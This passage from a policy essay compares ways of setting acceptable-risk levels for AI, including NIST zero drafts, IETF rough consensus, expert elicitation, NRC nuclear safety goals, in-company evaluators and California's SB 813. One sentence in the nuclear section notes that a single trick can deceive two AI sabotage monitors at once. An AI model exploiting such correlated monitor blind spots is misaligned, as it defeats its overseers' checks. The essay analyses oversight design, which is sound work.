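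When a committee tests whether two wordings differ in meaning, it should use a case that could plausibly arise before the next revision, because a determined lawyer can invent a strange case that distinguishes almost any two words. This rule is less reliable when models improve quickly, since a distinction that seems far-fetched this year may matter next year. But if a group of experts can't think of a plausible case in ten minutes, they can safely let an editor choose the word.

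## Reforms to drafting and decision-making

A reform can speed up the writing of a safety policy, improve the estimates behind it, or change who decides how much risk to accept. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to save time by allowing small drafting groups and letting a vote be skipped. The EU code's independent chairs kept companies from writing their own rules. Neither change set a level of acceptable risk, nor have most of the other reforms tried so far.

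### Zero drafts

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began a pilot project in March 2025 to give standards bodies a thorough first draft. NIST says that people who need AI standards repeatedly raised concerns that committees work too slowly and include too few kinds of experts. Adding experts to a committee usually makes it slower, so NIST consults them before the committee starts.

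The agency asks for suggestions and picks a topic. It publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it after more comments. Then it submits this "zero draft" to a standards body as a proposal, and the body's members can change anything in it.

NIST's consultation avoids some of the problems with comment forms. For its outline on testing, NIST (2025) accepted marked-up documents, lists of concerns, letters or any other convenient form, so readers could point out an omission without attaching the comment to an unrelated clause. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), on documenting datasets and models, prints material for the standard in ordinary type and the agency's reasoning in italics or boxes, so readers can challenge the reasoning before a clause is based on it.

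| Topic | Comments on outline closed | Full draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public documentation of datasets and models | 17 October 2025 | Published July 2026, comments until 16 September |
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | 12 September 2025 | Still an outline at the end of July 2026 |

NIST left two of the four topics it had offered for later: a map of AI terms, and ways to reduce risks from AI-generated content, such as watermarks. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the July text as the first document from the pilot, so NIST took 16 months to produce one full draft. NIST planned to revise the text at least once more before sending it to a standards body.

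Nobody can yet tell whether the method saves time, because any savings would have to come during the committee's work. The project's leader, Jesse Dunietz, left the question open in his 2026 slides (Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*).

A more basic worry is that whoever writes the first draft decides what the committee will argue about. If NIST leaves out a danger, members may never discuss it, since groups tend to talk about what they all have in front of them. NIST can reply that submissions become part of the public record, so anyone can see which suggestions it ignored, and that the standards body is free to start again. But a tired committee that already has a finished draft probably won't start again.

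NIST's zero drafts don't set a level of acceptable risk. NIST looks for topics that have a solid body of science and are mature enough to standardise, and acceptable risk from AI meets neither condition. The testing draft will rely on requirements that each organisation defines for itself. The documentation draft lists fields that developers "should or could" fill in, so it would not oblige them to fill in any.

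### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to communicate. Anyone can take part and nobody is formally a member, so a vote would be hard to organise. Voting would also let a majority ignore a serious flaw, while a rule of unanimity would let one stubborn person stop everything. The engineers' answer is "rough consensus", which Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, describes in a document also known as RFC 7282. It works roughly like this:

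1. The chair asks whether anybody cannot live with a proposal, rather than whether everybody likes it.
2. Objectors give their reasons.
3. The group changes the text to deal with an objection, or explains why the problem isn't serious enough to justify a change.
4. If an objector is still unhappy, the chair judges whether the group has really considered the point and whether the result still meets the technical requirements.
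5. The objector receives a reasoned explanation and can appeal.

The chair may gauge support without a count by asking people to hum for or against a proposal. A hundred supporters may not amount to rough consensus if five opponents have found a flaw that nobody has addressed. Under the CEN and CENELEC voting rules, by contrast, a large enough majority can approve a text without addressing the minority's objections.

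Resnick also rejects two common ways of reaching agreement. Sometimes objectors give up because they are tired, and sometimes two members agree to stop criticising each other's proposals, which leaves the flaws in both proposals uncorrected. His test would also catch many vague thresholds. If a member objects that nobody can tell which attacks count as "severe", the objection stands until somebody answers it, even if everyone else accepts the word.

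The IETF has used some form of rough consensus for decades, and its standards work well enough to run the internet. This is weak evidence for the method, because the engineers also test proposals by writing software that follows them. Resnick wrote his document partly because he thought working groups were drifting towards majority voting. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objects that an earlier version changed existing practice instead of clarifying it, since older guidelines had told groups to follow the "dominant view". The final document is informational and changes no procedure.

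The method has a serious limitation when applied to AI thresholds. Engineers can test whether a data format will break older software, but no experiment can settle a member's objection that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is too high. Resnick distinguishes real problems from matters of taste, and a chair could wrongly dismiss that objection as taste.

Rough consensus could still help a committee identify what it disagrees about. Once the group has dealt with objections to the estimate, the chair could record that members still differ over how much risk to accept, and pass that question to someone with the authority to decide it. The chair should not be able to declare consensus on how much risk is acceptable. None of the AI committees in the earlier cases appears to have adopted such a rule.

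### Structured expert elicitation

In an ordinary meeting, the first confident speaker may pull everyone else towards one number, and even a good chair can't recover estimates that members never mention. Structured expert elicitation tries to prevent this by collecting estimates in private. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion between two private rounds.

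Suppose drafters want to know how many of 100 ransomware attempts will succeed if criminals can use a new model. Four experts each privately give the lowest and highest plausible values, how confident they are that the true number lies in that range, and a best estimate. The best estimates are 2, 3, 3 and 12. The facilitator shows them to the group without names, and the expert who wrote 12 explains that she has seen gangs use a similar model to get past a common defence, which the others didn't know. In the second private round, the four experts' best estimates are 4, 5, 6 and 9.

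The average has risen only from 5 to 6, but all four estimates now take account of the same evidence. The experts don't have to agree, and the drafters can see how much their estimates still differ.

Studies in other fields suggest that these methods improve accuracy. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments in which Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 of 16 comparisons, and better than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight. In *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming and colleagues, 2018), 76 people predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Groups' combined estimates nearly always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved them further.

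Researchers have tried similar methods on AI risk with less encouraging results. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-term questions. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and revised them over several months. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, a gap that months of discussion had hardly narrowed.

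Both groups also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The experts put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

A later study by the same institute produced the kind of estimate needed for a risk threshold. The median biosecurity expert in the study estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. A rule against adding more than one percentage point to this risk would therefore stop such a model, but a two-point limit would allow it. Most of the experts did not expect models to have this ability until after 2030, but tests in 2025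 suggested that one already did.

Experts may share the same blind spots, and averaging their estimates can make them look more reliable than they are. There is also no long record against which to check forecasts of rare catastrophes. Drafters can partly address these problems by including questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how a model will score on a new test, and giving more weight to the experts who do well. They should also publish the full range of estimates, because a committee that sees only the average can't tell whether the experts nearly agreed or differed by a factor of eight.

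Elicitation produces an estimate, so someone else still has to choose between a threshold of one percentage point and one of two. Elicitation could also help decide when to start writing standards. A commenter on the post by O'Keefe and colleagues proposed regularly surveying experts on which safety practices are mature enough to become standards. That might stop a committee from starting work on a subject too early, as JTC 21 arguably did.

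### The nuclear safety goals

US law required nuclear reactors to provide "adequate protection", and Congress left regulators to decide what that meant. For two decades they judged designs without saying how much risk remained, partly because nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. They later introduced safety goals to state an acceptable risk first, so that engineers and inspectors could derive technical limits from it.

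*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the agency's work on safety goals from May 1979, two months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals that month and offered a trial set in October 1980. In 1981, the NRC held two workshops where people from industry, universities and public interest groups discussed the options. It published a proposal in 1982, revised it in 1983, tested it for two years and adopted the final policy in August 1986, just over seven years after the committee's 1979 recommendation.

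The proposals differed widely. An industry association suggested that a plant should raise the risk to the people most exposed by no more than 10 deaths a year per million people. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper limit of 100 per million, about the same as the ordinary risks of daily life, and a much lower target for designers. The advisory committee wanted each kind of risk to have both a limit that no plant could exceed and a stricter goal to aim for.

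The commissioners finally chose a comparison with risks that people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit was:

5 in 10,000 × 0.1% = 5 in 10 million

If 2,000 people lived within a mile of a plant, this would allow an average of one such death every thousand years. A second goal applied the same percentage to deaths from cancer. The normal cancer death rate was about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the limit was about 2 in a million a year.

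Small choices in the text changed how strict the goals were. The earlier versions averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the final version averaged it over everyone within 10 miles. This made the goal stricter because the average no longer included the many distant people who faced hardly any risk.

No calculation could show that a risk limit of 0.1 per cent was right. Many industry commenters wanted 1 per cent. The commissioners thought 0.1 per cent was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, but said that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

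The commissioners could not agree to keep every number in the 1983 text. The final policy dropped the goal that a large-scale core melt should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and it dropped the value of $1,000 placed on safety improvements for each unit of radiation dose avoided. Instead of the core-melt figure, the commissioners promised "reasonable assurance" that a severe core damage accident would not occur at a US plant. The final policy therefore had a number for the acceptable risk but only a description for the technical limit. The EU's AI Act does the reverse, giving an exact number for computing power but describing the risk that remains in a high-risk system only as "acceptable".

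In 1987, the advisory committee set out the steps from general safety goals to numerical targets for reactors. The general goals came first, followed by the two 0.1 per cent limits and then a target that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. To achieve this, the committee wanted core melts to happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the chance that a melt led to a large release to be below 1 in 10. Multiplying these figures gives 1 in 100,000, so a plant that only just met both targets would still have large releases ten times too often. Readers could not find this kind of gap in a policy that used only adjectives to describe acceptable risk.

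The goals mainly influenced the guidelines that officials use to decide whether existing plants need additional safety measures, according to a later paper by NRC staff. The goals themselves were never binding. During the trial period, staff compared a few past decisions with the goals and found that the decisions were generally consistent, though the result depended on how staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. This history supports the modest claim that regulators can agree on a numerical level of acceptable risk and make some use of it.

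AI developers lack the failure data that nuclear analysts use to estimate risk. Severe reactor accidents are rare too, but plants have recorded the failures of individual parts for years, and analysts can combine those failure rates into an estimate. If each of two backup generators fails to start once in 100 attempts, and nothing causes them to fail together, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. An AI company can't simply multiply the failure rates of two monitors that each miss one act of sabotage in 100, because a trick that deceives one may well deceive the other. Companies also replace their models within months, so any record of failures quickly goes out of date.

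Misuse is even harder to estimate. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. Cyberattacks and biological weapons, two of the main subjects of AI thresholds, also depend on what determined people choose to do.

The 0.1 per cent rule would need changes as well. A reactor accident mainly threatens people who live nearby, while an AI system could harm people across a country at once. If each of 340 million Americans faced an added yearly risk of death of 5 in 10 million, the expected toll would be 170 deaths a year. The same average could come from many small accidents or from a tiny chance of an enormous one. The advisory committee's 1980 proposal gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so one accident that killed 1,000 people would count about as much as 4,000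 accidents that each killed one. The final goals did not include this weighting, but an AI version probably should.

Stating an acceptable risk is useful even if nobody can measure the risk, because it gives engineers something to judge against. The advisory committee made this argument in 1979 in response to a similar complaint, while accepting that engineers would often have to rely on judgement. The argument works for AI too, provided nobody treats a rough estimate as proof that a model meets the goal. The delay is harder to excuse. If regulators began in December 2026 and took as long as the NRC, they would finish in early 2034. They could instead adopt a provisional level quickly and revise it after a trial period, as the NRC did in 1983.

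### Evaluators inside AI companies

A level of acceptable risk is of little use if only the company can see whether a model exceeds it. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, and Anthropic has begun to try something close to this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to have METR independently assess its models and safety practices.

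Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), describes how a law could require such reviews. Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to engage a qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models, and answers to reasonable questions. It would then publish a review covering the quality of the analysis, whether the redactions were appropriate, and any disagreement about the level of risk. The company could protect trade secrets but generally could not suppress criticism.

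In 2024, Anthropic wrote that it wasn't obvious what standards an outside tester should apply. Two years later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and wanted the government to be able to block a release. Those tests would still need a standard for testers to apply.

METR's work with Anthropic's unreleased models suggests that access improves the estimate, but METR didn't decide how much acceleration would be too much.

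Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Unless the company states in advance what would satisfy it, an evaluator can't judge whether it has made enough progress.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day, and need its goodwill to keep their access, may become too lenient. A regulator could reduce this danger by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a fee charged to all developers, and moving them between companies. Evaluators' right to publish their disagreements with the company also helps, but only if the company can't redact the supporting evidence.

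### California's SB 813

California has enacted a milder form of outside verification. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A company can call almost anyone an independent auditor, so the law creates an official status for auditors who meet the state's criteria.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up the system. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. It then publishes the criteria for becoming an "independent verification organization". An applicant must demonstrate its expertise, describe the tests and measures it proposes to use, and show how it handles conflicts of interest. A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend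 on the result. The agency will also have procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for example for misleading statements or poor security.

Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the system voluntary and flexible. A separate law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

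An earlier version of SB 813 would have come much closer to setting a level of acceptable risk. As the Assembly committee described it in July 2026, a seven-member state commission would have written a minimum standard for compliance with the law and an advanced standard for safety. Its members would have included the attorney general, an academic expert, and representatives of AI businesses, workers and civil society. The advanced standard would have had to include criteria for deciding whether a system's risk was appropriate, given its purpose, the people affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm.

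The signed law omits the commission and both standards. The verification organisations now propose their own measures, and the state approves the organisations without specifying what level of risk they should accept. Two of them could apply different limits to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and the developer could hire the more lenient one.

Supporters can point out that companies have a reason to seek a credible assessment anyway. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. A court would presumably give little weight to a careless audit. This may encourage better checks over time, but a court would only examine an audit after someone had been harmed and sued, and it would be assessing one company's care. The law also has no results yet. If the agency designates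 the first organisations in January 2028, their first annual reports won't arrive before January 2029.

### Proposals nobody has tried on AI risk

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest studying, and possibly creating, a new standards body devoted to the safety of very advanced AI. It would start and update standards quickly, publish them for free, and state how far each one reduces the worst risks when a company applies it properly. Stating the risk reduction would improve on standards that describe only a process. However, the body would take several years to build. A more serious problem, raised by a commenter on the post, is that standards usually spread good practice from the leading companies to the rest, so they have little effect on the leaders, whose models may be the most dangerous. A law could require the leaders to comply, but the new body would first have to be ahead of them on safety.

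A citizens' assembly is better suited to setting the acceptable level of risk. Its organisers invite people at random and choose a group that resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts on different sides, question them, discuss the issue in small groups with a facilitator, and then vote on recommendations. This addresses the problem that the people who would suffer from a catastrophe have almost no say in what probability of one is acceptable.

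South Korea used a similar process in 2017 to decide whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. The government stopped work on them and put the question to 471 citizens, who studied the arguments for a month and met for a final three-day session. Support for finishing the reactors rose from 37 to 60 per cent over the process, and the government resumed construction. The citizens chose between building and stopping, so they didn't have to state how much risk they would accept. No government appears to have asked a citizens' assembly to set an acceptable level of risk for AI.

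Members of a randomly chosen assembly wouldn't have to estimate probabilities such as 1 in 10,000, which many people would doubt they could judge. Experts could tell them, for example, that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack is 2 per cent without a new model, and ask whether they would accept 2.5 or 3 per cent in return for the model's expected benefits. Many people would also doubt that members could resist the influence of organisers, who select the experts and word the questions. This is harder to address, but companies and their critics could each choose some of the experts, and two assemblies could consider the same question separately. If one accepted 2.5 per cent and the other refused it, legislators would know that the figure depended heavily on who took part.
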